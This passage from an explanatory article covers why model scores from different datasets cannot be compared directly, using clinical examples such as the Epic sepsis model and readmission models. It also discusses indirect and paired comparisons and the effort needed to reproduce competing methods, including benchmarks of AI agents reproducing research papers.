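| KDD, research | Organisers strongly encourage authors to publish code and data |
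| MICCAI | Organisers encourage open data but accept that some authors can't release theirs, and value a detailed description |
| MIDL | Authors may use private data where ethically justified; organisers strongly encourage a public dataset or an openly described protocol |
| ECML-PKDD, applied | Authors with proprietary data may release part of it or add experiments on public data |
| RecSys, industry | Authors may rely on commercial data and proprietary results |
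| ACL, industry | Organisers welcome real-world systems with or without proprietary data |

Only the first two rows contain strict requirements, and they cover papers about datasets, evaluations and reproductions. A team that proposes a new readmission model would normally submit to a different track. Even the NeurIPS rules on hosting data apply only to papers that introduce new data. NeurIPS also tells reviewers that a "no" answer on the checklist is typically not a reason to reject a paper.

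NeurIPS makes an exception for sensitive data such as medical records, which authors may put behind an application process. The process must already exist, be open to a large part of the public, give quick answers and be sure to last for many years. NeurIPS cites the system at PhysioNet, the site that hosts MIMIC, as a good example. Authors who restrict access for other reasons risk rejection.

KDD lets authors choose whether to pledge, at submission, to release their code or data. Reviewers may count a pledge in the paper's favour, and if the authors break it, KDD may withdraw the paper's acceptance.

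ECML-PKDD has the most useful rule for comparing methods. Its 2026 call offers two alternatives to full release, whereas in 2024 it explicitly accepted proprietary data in the same track. The better alternative is an extra experiment on public data, which gives outsiders a score they can try to beat. The other is an anonymised sample, which shows them what the data looks like but may be too small or too altered to reproduce a score. MICCAI's alternative, a detailed description, is the weakest of the three because outsiders have to reimplement the method before they can compare anything with it, and such attempts often fail.

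### When private data is the better test

Some conference organisers push authors towards operational data, with some justification. The *Applied Research Papers* track at CIKM, a conference on information and knowledge management, requires figures on how a system performed and how much people used it after launch, which no public benchmark can supply. The organisers reject without review any paper that lacks these figures. DSAA's *Call for Papers* for applications of data science also asks for problems on real-life data, though ideally with results that others can reproduce from a public code repository.

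The argument for testing on one's own data is strongest when someone has to decide whether to use a model. Suppose the Shanghai hospital is considering team A's model. The managers need to know whether it works on their own patients, with the information their staff have on the day. Records from Boston can't settle that, but recent records from Shanghai can come close, and a trial on the wards would be better still.

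Research on other medical models supports this. Wu and colleagues cite a large study in which a model's performance depended heavily on which patients' data it was trained on. When researchers trained models on images from several hospitals, the models often learned to identify an image's hospital and use that as a shortcut. Wu and colleagues also cite an argument that a model can be valuable even if it works for only one group of patients. On that view, a poor score on a public benchmark needn't count against a model intended only for that group.

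Wu and colleagues don't conclude that private tests are enough. Without the code and data, other researchers can't tell where a model works and where it fails, so they have to trust the authors even on the claim that it works locally. The value of local data also doesn't justify leaving out a baseline. Team A can calculate LACE for the same Shanghai patients, or run a competitor's released code on them, without sharing any records outside the hospital.

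Crick and colleagues wanted conferences to penalise papers that don't use public benchmarks, unless the authors can justify it. CIKM's applied track would reject a paper that reported only benchmark scores. Authors can meet both demands by testing on their own data and on a public benchmark, as Jiang and colleagues did. Their New York test is the better guide for New York hospitals, and researchers elsewhere can try to beat their score on MIMIC-III.

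## Why can scores from different datasets not be compared?

A score depends on the test as well as on the method. One can write the score of method m on dataset d as a sum:

S(m, d) = Q(m) + D(d) + I(m, d) + ε

Q(m) is the quality of the method, or how well it does on average over many datasets. D(d) is the difficulty of the dataset, which raises or lowers every method's score by the same amount. It depends on which patients were chosen, how the outcome was defined and how the methods were scored. I(m, d) is the interaction, or how much better or worse this method does on this dataset than Q and D alone would predict. For example, a model that relies on blood tests will do unusually badly at a hospital that orders few of them. ε is sampling noise, which comes from chance differences in which patients ended up in the test set.

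A reader who compares two papers wants to know Q(A) − Q(B). If team A tested only on dataset 1 and team B only on dataset 2, the difference between their scores is

[Q(A) − Q(B)] + [D(1) − D(2)] + [I(A, 1) − I(B, 2)] + noise

The papers supply only the total. Take the two real readmission models, which had AUROCs of 0.743 in Shanghai and 0.64 in Argentina. Even if there were no interaction and no noise, at least three explanations would fit these scores:

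| Explanation | Shanghai method on Argentine patients | Argentine method on Shanghai patients | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two datasets are equally hard | 0.743 | 0.640 | Shanghai, by 0.103 |
| The two methods are equally good | 0.640 | 0.743 | Neither |
| The Argentine patients are much harder to predict | 0.590 | 0.793 | Argentina, by 0.05 |

The explanations differ only in the two scores that nobody has measured. Larger test sets wouldn't help tell them apart, because they shrink only ε. With a million test patients at each hospital, the two AUROCs would have almost no noise, but all three rows would still fit them.

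### The share of positive cases

Part of D is arithmetic. Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 0.8, so it flags 80% of the people who have a disease, and a specificity of 0.9, so it flags 10% of those who don't. Many papers summarise such a classifier by its F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of sensitivity (also called recall) and precision. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the disease. The table shows this classifier's results on two groups of 1,000 people.

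| | Half have the disease | 5% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people flagged | 400 of 500 | 40 of 50 |
| Healthy people flagged | 50 of 500 | 95 of 950 |
| Precision | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| F1 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Accuracy | 85.0% | 89.5% |

The F1 score halves although the classifier hasn't changed. The second group has many more healthy people, so the same 10% error rate among them produces more false alarms than there are sick people. Accuracy rises, so the second result looks better on accuracy but worse on F1.

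For a sensitivity s, a specificity c and a share π of positive cases, the formula is

F1 = 2sπ / (sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π) + π)

A better classifier, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95, has an F1 score of only 0.63 when 5% of people are sick. In a table of published F1 scores, it would rank well below the first classifier, which has a score of 0.84. Small differences in prevalence also change the score. At the readmission rates of the Shanghai and Argentine hospitals, 13.0% and 11.6%, the first classifier would have F1 scores of 0.65 and 0.62.

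If a paper reports sensitivity and specificity, readers can put them into the formula with any prevalence. That correction works only if both figures stay the same on the other dataset, and they often don't.

### Easy and hard cases

Prevalence doesn't affect the AUROC, because the AUROC depends only on how often the model ranks a sick patient above a healthy one. Adding more sick patients of the same kind doesn't change how often this happens.

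The AUROC does change with the kind of patients in the test. Suppose a model ranks a sick patient above a healthy one 95% of the time when the healthy one has only a sprained ankle, and 70% of the time when the healthy one is in bed with some other serious illness. If w is the share of healthy patients with minor complaints, then

AUROC = 0.95w + 0.70(1 − w)

A dataset where 80% of the healthy patients have minor complaints gives an AUROC of 0.90. One where only 20% do gives 0.75.

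Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, a US company that supplies hospitals with patient-record software, offers a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's second version had an AUROC of 0.89 on 198,494 visits to one group of US hospitals. But in 68% of the visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and only 0.3% of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the same model's AUROC was 0.75.

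A hospital that counted everyone who arrived would therefore publish a score of 0.89, while one that counted only these admissions would publish 0.75 for the same model. Dutta and colleagues attribute the drop in sicker groups to "risk compression". Patients on wards and in intensive care mostly have abnormal readings already, so their risks are all fairly high and hard to rank.

Which group of patients a model scores better on can depend on the metric. Dutta and colleagues also calculated the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which depends on prevalence because precision does. In the most urgent group of emergency patients, where 18.2% had sepsis, the AUROC was 0.74 and the AUPRC was 0.34. In a much less urgent group, where 0.1% had sepsis, the AUROC was 0.95 and the AUPRC was 0.04, though these figures are rough because the group had only 30 cases of sepsis.

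### One sepsis model at many hospitals

The first version of Epic's model is a well-known example of a score that didn't hold up elsewhere. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Epic reported only a 95% confidence interval for the AUROC, 0.76 to 0.83, from studies at three sites. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test on almost 40,000 admissions to their own hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63.

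Both tests used the same model, so Q cancels and the whole gap of 13 to 20 points comes from the other terms. The patients and the definition of the outcome both differed. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its start to the moment a doctor intervened. His team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities, and ignored any alert that came after a doctor had already acted. Singh said Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis but had measured something less useful. We can't tell from the two published figures alone how much of the gap came from the patients and how much from the definition.

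Later studies found that the hospital affects scores a lot even when researchers use the same testing method. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarises a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. This is consistent with AUROC being independent of prevalence, because hospitals with more sepsis also tend to have sicker patients without sepsis, who are harder to tell apart from patients with it.

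The meta-analysis combined that study with two others, for a total of 922,754 cases, and got a pooled AUROC of 0.65. Its heterogeneity index was 99.7%, which means that sampling noise could explain almost none of the variation between the results. The large number of cases reduced the noise but not the differences between hospitals.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. It used the same definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, and the same metrics at all four.

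| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Share of sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 38.9% | 0.82 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 44.2% | 0.85 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 71.5% | 0.90 |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 60.3% | 0.92 |

The 95% confidence interval for each AUROC extends about one point either way, so a ten-point range is too wide to be due to chance. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting infections that patients already have on arrival than those that develop in hospital. The model also can't give reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood count, and hospitals differ in how quickly they do one, so the researchers had to exclude 30.1% of the sepsis cases at Michigan but only 9.8% at Emory.

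Each health system had fine-tuned the model on its own past patients, so these are four versions of one model. Some of the range may therefore reflect differences in how well the tuning worked.

Wong and colleagues also calculated the old model's scores for the same patients. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new model beat it at all four sites. Yet the ranges overlap. If one paper had reported the old model only at its best site and another had reported the new model only at Michigan, readers would have seen 0.84 against 0.82 and concluded that the old model was better. (The new model's lead may be slightly inflated, because doctors were seeing its alerts and not the old model's. An alert could prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that count towards the definition of sepsis.)

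Despite this evidence, Wong and colleagues remark that the new model's AUROC is generally lower than the figures reported for three rival sepsis models, COMPOSER, TREWS and Sepsis Watch. Those figures come from other patients, so they are weak evidence that the rivals are better. Dutta and colleagues more cautiously say that differences between patient populations make such comparisons difficult. One of the models they mention, DeepAISE, had an AUROC of 0.90 in intensive care. That is about the same as the Epic model's 0.89 overall and much higher than the Epic model's 0.76 for predicting sepsis within eight hours in intensive care, but neither comparison is like for like.

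### Different definitions on the same patients

The same model can get very different scores on the same patients when researchers change the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues repeated their test on 198,494 visits with three standard definitions. The AUROC was 0.94 with the definition that Medicare uses to judge hospitals (2,366 cases), 0.89 with Sepsis-3 (5,832 cases), and 0.85 with the one that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance (3,881 cases). This range of 0.09 is about as large as the range between Wong and colleagues' four health systems.

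In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) kept the definition fixed as well and changed only what counts as one case. They used 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. The model's AUROC was 0.86 when they gave each stay a single score and 0.62 when they judged its predictions hour by hour.

Medical papers usually use the first method, which Tuttle and colleagues argue makes the model look better than it is. For a patient who developed sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before it started. For everyone else, they took the highest score of the whole stay. This leaves out false alarms earlier in a sepsis patient's stay. Patients without sepsis also typically stayed under five hours, compared with nearly seven days for those with sepsis, so the model had fewer chances to raise a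 false alarm about them.

The hour-by-hour method has its own arbitrary choices, such as how far ahead the model should predict. Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions, with a 12-hour limit, and got AUROCs from 0.75 to 0.85. A reader comparing two sepsis models therefore has to check the definition of sepsis, the unit of scoring and the time limit, as well as the patients.

### One public source, many datasets

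Using the same public source doesn't make scores comparable if each team selects its own patients from it. *Reproducibility in critical care* (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2017), the review mentioned earlier, examined 28 studies that predicted deaths from MIMIC records. The reviewers rebuilt the group of patients, or cohort, for each of the studies' 38 experiments as best they could. They then trained the same two standard models on every cohort, with the same kinds of measurements as inputs and no tuning.

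In 22 of the experiments, the task was to predict death in hospital. Gradient boosting, one of the standard models, had an AUROC that ranged from 0.790 to 0.982 across these cohorts. The method was the same each time and all the patients came from one Boston hospital, so the 19-point range comes from which patients the original researchers chose and which hours of data they used.

The lowest score came from 2,251 patients with sepsis, using measurements from their first 24 hours. The highest came from 29,572 patients, using data from their entire stay. Death is much easier to predict when the data includes the patient's last hours, but the prediction is then of little use to a doctor. Smaller changes to the time window also affect the score. On one cohort of 11,648 patients, gradient boosting scored 0.906 with 24 hours of data, 0.923 with 48 and 0.931 with 72.

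Readers often can't correct for these choices because the papers don't describe them fully. In the worst case, Johnson and colleagues' attempt to recreate a study's patient group produced 21,969 patients, while the original had 10,202. Some papers didn't state the minimum length of stay, or whether a patient who returned to intensive care counted twice. Others reported using only medical intensive-care patients, which could refer to the patient's ward or to the team treating them. Several studies of deaths within a year seem to have excluded patients who died in hospital, but the papers didn't mention it. Only three of the 28 studies had published their code. Johnson and colleagues didn't ask the researchers for missing details, so asking might have resolved some of these ambiguities.

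Four of the experiments used a ready-made set of 4,000 patients from a 2012 competition, and there the number of patients matched exactly. Their published AUROCs ranged from 0.818 to 0.860, and differences in patient selection can't be the reason. (Scores on one benchmark can still disagree because of the rest of the protocol.)

Gradient boosting did at least as well as the best published model in 82% of the experiments, and logistic regression, a much simpler method, did so in 64%. These results are weak evidence that the published models were poor, because the rebuilt cohorts often differed from the originals and many of the studies mainly addressed something else, predicting deaths only as a quick check. Johnson and colleagues conclude, more cautiously, that preparing the data matters a great deal and gets too little attention. Wu and colleagues have the same complaint about AI in healthcare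 generally, where teams handle missing values and scale their measurements in different ways.

### Comparing through a shared baseline

Medical statisticians have long had to compare treatments that nobody has tested against each other. One trial may have compared drug A with a placebo, and another drug B with a placebo, on different patients. Bucher, Guyatt and colleagues warned in *The results of direct and indirect treatment comparisons in meta-analysis* (1997) that comparing the patients who took A with those who took B is prone to bias and no better than comparing observational data. They proposed comparing each drug's advantage over the placebo instead.

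The same idea works for predictive models if both teams tested the same baseline. Call the baseline 0. Team A's gain over it on dataset 1 is

S(A, 1) − S(0, 1) = Q(A) − Q(0) + [I(A, 1) − I(0, 1)] + noise

The difficulty D(1) has cancelled, because it affects the new method and the baseline equally. D(2) cancels from team B's gain in the same way. Subtracting one gain from the other also removes Q(0), which leaves

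Q(A) − Q(B) + interactions + noise

Suppose method A scores 0.86 on its dataset, where the baseline scores 0.82, and method B scores 0.91 on a different dataset, where the baseline scores 0.88. B's raw score is higher by 0.05. But subtracting the baseline scores to cancel the difference in difficulty between the datasets leaves A with a gain of 0.04 and B with a gain of 0.03, so A is ahead by 0.01.

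A's lead of 0.01 is too small to show that A is better. If each gain has a standard error of 0.01, the standard error of the difference between them is √(0.01² + 0.01²), or about 0.014. The 95% interval for A's lead then runs from about −0.018 to 0.038, so B could easily be the better method. Each team would need nearly eight times as many test cases for a lead of 0.01 to be statistically significant.

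Indirect comparisons need more test cases because they combine the noise of two experiments. To match the precision of a direct test of A against B on n cases, an indirect comparison needs about 2n cases on each of the two datasets, or 4n in total.

The calculation also assumes no interaction, meaning that each method's gain over the baseline would be the same on the other dataset. The second sepsis model shows roughly how wrong this can be. Across the four health systems, the old model's AUROC had a range of 0.19 and the new model's had a range of 0.10. If the new model's gain had been the same everywhere, the two ranges would have been equal. The gain must therefore have varied by at least 0.09 between sites, nine times the lead in the example. Some of that variation is probably due to the local fine-tuning, which the old model didn't have.

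Even without real data, there is a reason to doubt that gains stay constant across datasets. AUROC can't exceed 1, so a method has less room to improve on an easy dataset. In the example, the baseline was 0.18 short of a perfect score on A's dataset and 0.12 short on B's. Method A closed 22% of its gap and method B closed 25%, so B is ahead again by this measure. If gains are constant in points, they can't also be constant as a share of the gap, and we can't tell from the four scores which assumption is closer to the truth.

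Liao and colleagues use the term "algorithm transfer" for cases where a method that beats a baseline on one dataset also beats it on another. For example, ResNets, a type of neural network for images, beat an older design called VGG on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of everyday photographs. However, one study found that models with higher accuracy on ImageNet were not likely to do better on a large collection of chest X-rays. Liao and colleagues expect more transfer between closely related tasks, so an indirect comparison between two readmission datasets should be safer than one between a readmission dataset and a sepsis dataset.

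Johnson and colleagues rebuilt the patient cohorts from two earlier papers and tested gradient boosting on both. Grnarova and colleagues had reported an AUROC of 0.963 for deaths in hospital, and Hoogendoorn and colleagues had reported 0.841, a difference of 12 points. Gradient boosting scored 0.982 and 0.880 on the rebuilt cohorts, better than the published model in each case. Since the same method differed by ten points between the cohorts, only about two points of the original gap could come from the models. Even those two points are doubtful, because the rebuilt cohorts weren't exact copies (Hoogendoorn and colleagues had 13,923 patients and the rebuilt version had 17,545).

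An indirect comparison is still much better than comparing raw scores, and it takes a new team very little work. LACE is a good baseline for a readmission model because it is a fixed formula with nothing to tune, so a team can't make its gain look larger by tuning the baseline carelessly. If two papers have no baseline in common, statisticians can try to adjust for differences between the patients, but this works only if they have measured everything that affects the outcome.

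### Testing both methods on the same cases

Running both methods on the same test cases, known as pairing, removes D without any need for a third method. It also reduces the noise. The variance of the difference between two scores is

Var(S_A − S_B) = Var(S_A) + Var(S_B) − 2ρ√(Var(S_A) × Var(S_B))

where ρ is the correlation between the two scores' sampling errors. With separate test sets ρ is zero, and the variances simply add up. When the methods share a test set, ρ is usually well above zero, because an unusually hard sample of patients lowers both scores together.

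To see how much this matters, go back to the invented teams A and B, whose models had accuracies of 89% and 90%. Suppose each had tested on 2,000 patients of its own. The standard error of the difference would be

√((0.89 × 0.11 + 0.90 × 0.10) / 2,000) ≈ 0.0097

B's lead of one point is about one standard error, which could easily be luck.

Now suppose both models got those accuracies on the same 2,000 patients. They would probably agree about most of them. Say that only B was right about 40 patients (2%) and only A was right about 20 (1%). The other 1,940 patients, whom both models got right or both got wrong, make no difference to the comparison. The formula for the variance becomes

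Var = (b + a − (b − a)²) / n

where b is the share of patients whom only B got right, a is the share whom only A got right, and n is the number of patients. This gives a standard error of 0.0039, so the same one-point lead is now about 2.6 standard errors and unlikely to be luck. The teams would need more than six times as many patients each to get the same precision from separate test sets.

Pairing helps more when the models make similar mistakes. Two models that learn from the same columns of a patient's record tend to fail on the same people, so their errors are highly correlated. The correlation is probably lower between a model that reads doctors' notes and one that uses only billing codes. Researchers need both models' predictions for each patient to calculate it.

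Testing both models on the same dataset doesn't remove the interaction between model and data. If both run only on Shanghai patients, the measured difference is Q(A) − Q(B) plus however much better the Shanghai data suits A than B. That is the right quantity for the Shanghai hospital, but researchers who want to claim that a method is better in general have to repeat the comparison on several datasets and see whether the lead persists, as Wong and colleagues did with the two sepsis models. Liao and colleagues sampled 103 benchmark papers from four leading conferences and found that more than 65% used three datasets or fewer.

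## What does it take to run or rebuild a competitor on your own data?

Suppose team A wants to show that its readmission model beats five published ones on the same Shanghai patients. It has to get all five working inside its own hospital. If a model's code is public, the team has to find it, get it running, reproduce the published score on the published data, convert the hospital's records to a format the code can read, and retune the model for the new patients. If the code isn't public, the team must also write it from the paper's description.

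### Finding the code

Gundersen and colleagues describe a sensible way to search for a paper's code. They looked for a link in the paper, then searched Google for the name of the study, once alone and once with the word "github" (a site where researchers often publish code), and then checked the main authors' web pages. They also checked who had written any code they found, since other people sometimes publish their own versions of a method.

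For recent conference papers the search usually succeeds. To build a test for AI agents, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, had a language model work out what the authors of 1,000 NeurIPS 2025 papers had released. It fully verified 687 of them:

| What an outsider can get | Share of the 687 papers |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights (the numbers the model learned) | 33% |
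| Code and data, but no weights | 44% |
| Data, but no code | 13% |
| Something essential is out of reach | 5% |
| The paper has no experiments | 5% |

About 77% had usable code. The rate may be lower among the 313 papers that the model couldn't fully verify. People checked the model's answers for only 200 papers, and the 100 papers in the final test came from those. Salunkhe and colleagues also counted anything that required a permission request as unavailable, which would include MIMIC-IV.

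A paper's code link may not include all the code. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, had an AI agent inspect 100 randomly chosen NeurIPS 2025 papers that contained experiments. The agent found code for 87 of them, but it found the code behind every result it traced for only eight. Eleven researchers checked 120 of the discrepancies it reported and judged 10% of them wrong or trivial, but that check doesn't show how often the agent missed code that was there.

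Team A mainly needs the method, so missing pieces matter less to it than to someone checking the whole paper. Gundersen and colleagues found five papers that released the method but not the experiment scripts, and they still reproduced most of them.

### Getting the software to run

A typical research program depends on dozens of software packages written by other people, and new versions of those packages often break old code. If the authors listed the exact versions, the team can install the same ones. Otherwise it has to guess them from the paper's date. Some authors avoid the problem by releasing a container, a file that bundles the program with the packages it needs.

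Hardware can also cause problems. Salunkhe and colleagues ran their agents on a cluster with ARM processors, and some packages had no prebuilt version for those chips. One agent, MiniMax-M2.7, failed on five papers for this reason. Another, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, successfully rebuilt a missing package from source on one paper. On a different paper, it used a substitute package without checking it, and the grader disqualified the result. A substitute package can change a score without causing an error.

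Software problems of this kind were the main cause of failure in only 24 of the agents' 400 runs, so they usually hinder the work without stopping it. Wolter and Veeramacheneni (2025), in *Position*, argue that better software engineering by researchers would make earlier results easier to verify. But some experiments can no longer be repeated. In July 2026 the research-review company SAI published an audit of the 168 papers that the ICML conference had selected for oral presentation. Four of them relied on models that had since gone offline, according to 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, a Chinese news article.

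### Reproducing the published score first

Before running a competitor on new patients, team A can check its installation by reproducing the method's published score on the original dataset. Suppose a method with a published AUROC of 0.74 on MIMIC-IV scores 0.65 in Shanghai. The Shanghai patients may be harder to predict, or team A may have made a mistake. If the team has already obtained about 0.74 on MIMIC-IV, it can largely rule out a mistake in the installation.

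Problems with the data can make a method harder to rebuild. Gundersen and colleagues recorded 20 types of problem across the 22 papers they tried to reproduce. In five cases the dataset online didn't match the one in the paper, and in four the authors hadn't described how they split the data. All nine cases were in papers the team failed to reproduce.

Gundersen and colleagues also found that messy code hardly mattered. For example, unspecified random seeds and unclear code versions came up only in papers they did reproduce. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because only papers that come with code can have problems with it, and nearly all of those papers were reproduced. With almost as many types of problem as papers, the study can't separate the harm done by messy code from the benefit of having code at all.

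Using the paper's own main script seems to help. In Salunkhe and colleagues' test, 58 of the 73 successful runs (79%) used it, compared with 160 of the 299 failed runs (54%). The released files are also worth checking against the paper, because for seven papers they contained a setting that differed from the published one. One of SAI's papers advertised training only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released version trained 6.31%.

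If the competitor was tested only on private data, team A can't do this check itself, even if the code is public. It can ask the authors to run the released version on their own data and confirm the score. Without that confirmation, a low score in Shanghai will remain ambiguous.

### Moving to the new data

Code written for MIMIC-IV reads particular tables, with American billing codes and notes in English. A team using its own records has to map them onto that layout. The mapping is rarely exact, and mistakes in it are easy to miss. For example, American hospitals record blood glucose in milligrams per decilitre and Chinese hospitals in millimoles per litre, and the numbers differ by a factor of 18. A normal Chinese reading of 5.5 would be a medical emergency in the American unit, so a cleaning step that deletes implausible values could remove nearly every glucose reading without warning.

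Some of the method's inputs will be missing from the team's data. The team then has to drop them, as happened with haemoglobin and sodium in a test of the HOSPITAL score, or find substitutes. Either way, the team is testing a modified version of the method and should state this in the paper.

The released weights are of limited use here, because they reflect the patients the model learned from. Team A's own model learned from Shanghai patients, so its competitors should normally learn from them too. That takes the training code and a new search for good settings, since the best ones for Boston may not be the best for Shanghai. (Whether authors search as hard on a competitor's behalf as on their own is a separate question.)

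### When there is no code

Without code, the team has to reconstruct every decision from the paper, and papers leave a lot out. Gundersen and colleagues found ambiguous descriptions of the implementation in 12 of the 22 papers they examined. For example, a paper may name two ways of doing a step without specifying which one produced the results.

The biggest record of such work comes from Edward Raff, a researcher at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, who spent eight years writing machine-learning methods from scratch for a software library. His article in The Gradient, *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, summarises his 2019 study of the results. He counted every paper he had tried to reproduce up to 2017, except those whose code he had already looked at and those by people he knew. That left 255 papers, of which he reproduced 162, or 63.5%.

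He sent questions about 50 papers to their authors. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied (85%), but only one of the other 24 (4%). If those 50 are among the 255 he attempted, he reproduced 139 of the remaining 205 (68%) without asking anyone. This suggests he asked mostly when he was already stuck.

The replies probably helped, but the gap between 85% and 4% may overstate their effect. Authors who answer email may also have written clearer papers or be more confident that their method works. Still, an email takes little time, so team A should send all five on the first day.

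Raff also looked for features that made a paper easier to rebuild. Stated hyperparameters and clear writing helped. Papers with detailed pseudocode (a program outlined in semi-formal notation) did no better than papers with none. Papers with released code did hardly any better than those without, but Raff deliberately never used the code, so this shows only that the papers themselves weren't much easier to follow.

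He avoided the code because he wanted to test the papers. He argues that if nobody can rebuild a method from its description, the paper may have missed what makes the method work, and the authors' code may contain bugs that improve the results. Team A's choice is more practical. Re-running the competitor's code preserves any bugs in it, while re-implementing the method introduces new ones, for which the competitor can reasonably blame team A.

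All 255 attempts depended on Raff's skills. He failed on every Bayesian and fairness paper he tried, which he attributes to his background. He considers 62% a lower bound, since specialists might succeed where he failed. But he also had years of practice and chose methods that suited his library, so a team new to a topic could easily do worse.

### What 40 hours of work achieves

Gundersen and colleagues set a time limit, which makes their study more useful for planning. They took the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, set aside eight of the 30 because the data or hardware was out of reach, and allowed up to 40 hours of focused work on each of the others. They used the original code where it existed and otherwise wrote their own.

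| | Fully reproduced | Partly reproduced | Failed | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data (7 papers) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only (15 papers) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

They therefore reproduced six of seven papers (86%) at least partly when they had code, and five of 15 (33%) when they didn't. With so few papers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 97% with code and from 15% to 58% without it. If code made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 6% of the time. It makes sense that having code helps, and other evidence supports this, but the 86% figure is too imprecise to plan around.

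The definitions are also generous. A paper counted as "fully reproduced" if every experiment the team completed matched, even if others were unfinished, and as "partly reproduced" if a single experiment matched. The team finished every experiment in only three of the 22 papers and ran out of time on 12. Unfinished experiments are less of a problem for team A, which needs each competitor to work on one task and doesn't have to repeat a whole paper.

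On average, the attempts took about 25 hours with code and 35 without. These averages include attempts that the team gave up on early and others that the 40-hour limit cut short, so they don't show how long a successful attempt takes.

Other estimates suggest that 40 hours is tight. In a university course described by Yildiz et al. (2020), students worked on one paper in groups of two to four, each spending about 13 hours a week for eight weeks. That comes to 208 to 416 hours per paper, although they were students and also had to write a blog post.

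Gundersen and colleagues attempted only competitors with public data, so their rates are probably too optimistic for a competitor whose data is private.

### What AI agents have changed

An AI agent is a language model that can run commands and use the output to choose what to do next. It can install packages, fix errors and write missing code, which is most of the work described above. Several groups have measured how well agents do this work.

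*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, April 2025) tested how well AI agents could replicate 20 ICML 2024 papers. The agents had to write all the code themselves, without looking at the original code. A language model graded each attempt against a checklist that the paper's authors had helped write. The 20 checklists had 8,316 items in total, and the score is the weighted share of items satisfied. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%.

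Starace and colleagues also hired people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for an agent using OpenAI's o1. The agent led early on, but its score stalled after about an hour.

By August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team was reporting 93.0% for its model Qwen3.8-Max on the Code-Dev version of PaperBench, in which the grader reads the code and nobody runs it. That score should be compared with o1's 43.4% on the same version in 2025, not with the 21% from 16 months earlier, which came from a different version. The comparison with o1 is still rough, because the grader and the agent's set-up had also changed. Even so, the rise is very large, and GPT-5.6 Sol (90.5%) and Claude Fable 5 (88.8%) scored nearly as high as Qwen3.8-Max.

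A high Code-Dev score means that the code looks right to another model. Starace and colleagues found only a weak correlation between o1's scores on the two versions of the benchmark. Team A needs a method that trains properly and gives the right numbers, so code that only looks right is not enough.

*RECLAIM*, from September 2026, comes closer to that. Salunkhe and colleagues chose 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers and set one published number from each as a target, taken from the experiment that needed the least computing to support the paper's main claim. One target was an accuracy of 79.42% on a set of satellite images. The agents got the paper, everything its authors had released and limited time on graphics processors (GPUs). They succeeded if an experiment they ran themselves came close enough to the target.

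| What the authors released | Best agent | Papers reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 of 34 (41%) |
| Code and data | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9 of 33 (27%) |
| Data only | Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 of 33 (15%) |

Without code, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced four of the 33 papers. The gap between that and its result with everything is too large to be due to chance, but the drop from 41% to 27% could easily be. Team A has to retrain its competitors anyway, so 27% is probably the better guide to what this agent could do for the team.

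More computing time would not have helped much, since the failed runs used only 29% of their budget on average. The most common mistake, in 63 of the 400 runs, was writing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Like the successful agents, a human team that has to rebuild something should test that part first and only then spend its budget on the full experiment.

These rates probably understate what agents can do now. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, and ran each agent only once per paper. They had no human attempts to compare with. In 76 runs the agent followed the method faithfully but missed the published number, and some of those misses may be due to random variation or errors in the papers. Agents do far better when the code is known to work. Salunkhe and colleagues note that recent models have nearly solved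 CORE-Bench, where agents re-run code from papers that people have already reproduced.

### Why the tests give such different numbers

The largest reproduction effort so far was Hugging Face's public event *ICML 2026 Agent Repro*, which ran from 15 July to 2 August 2026. Participants picked papers from the conference, had their own agents try to reproduce them and published a log of each attempt. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 people produced 6,816 logs covering 2,226 papers. An automated judge confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers, and the results of 266 papers (12%) were fully reproduced. In 23% of all the papers, at least one claim was false or disputed.

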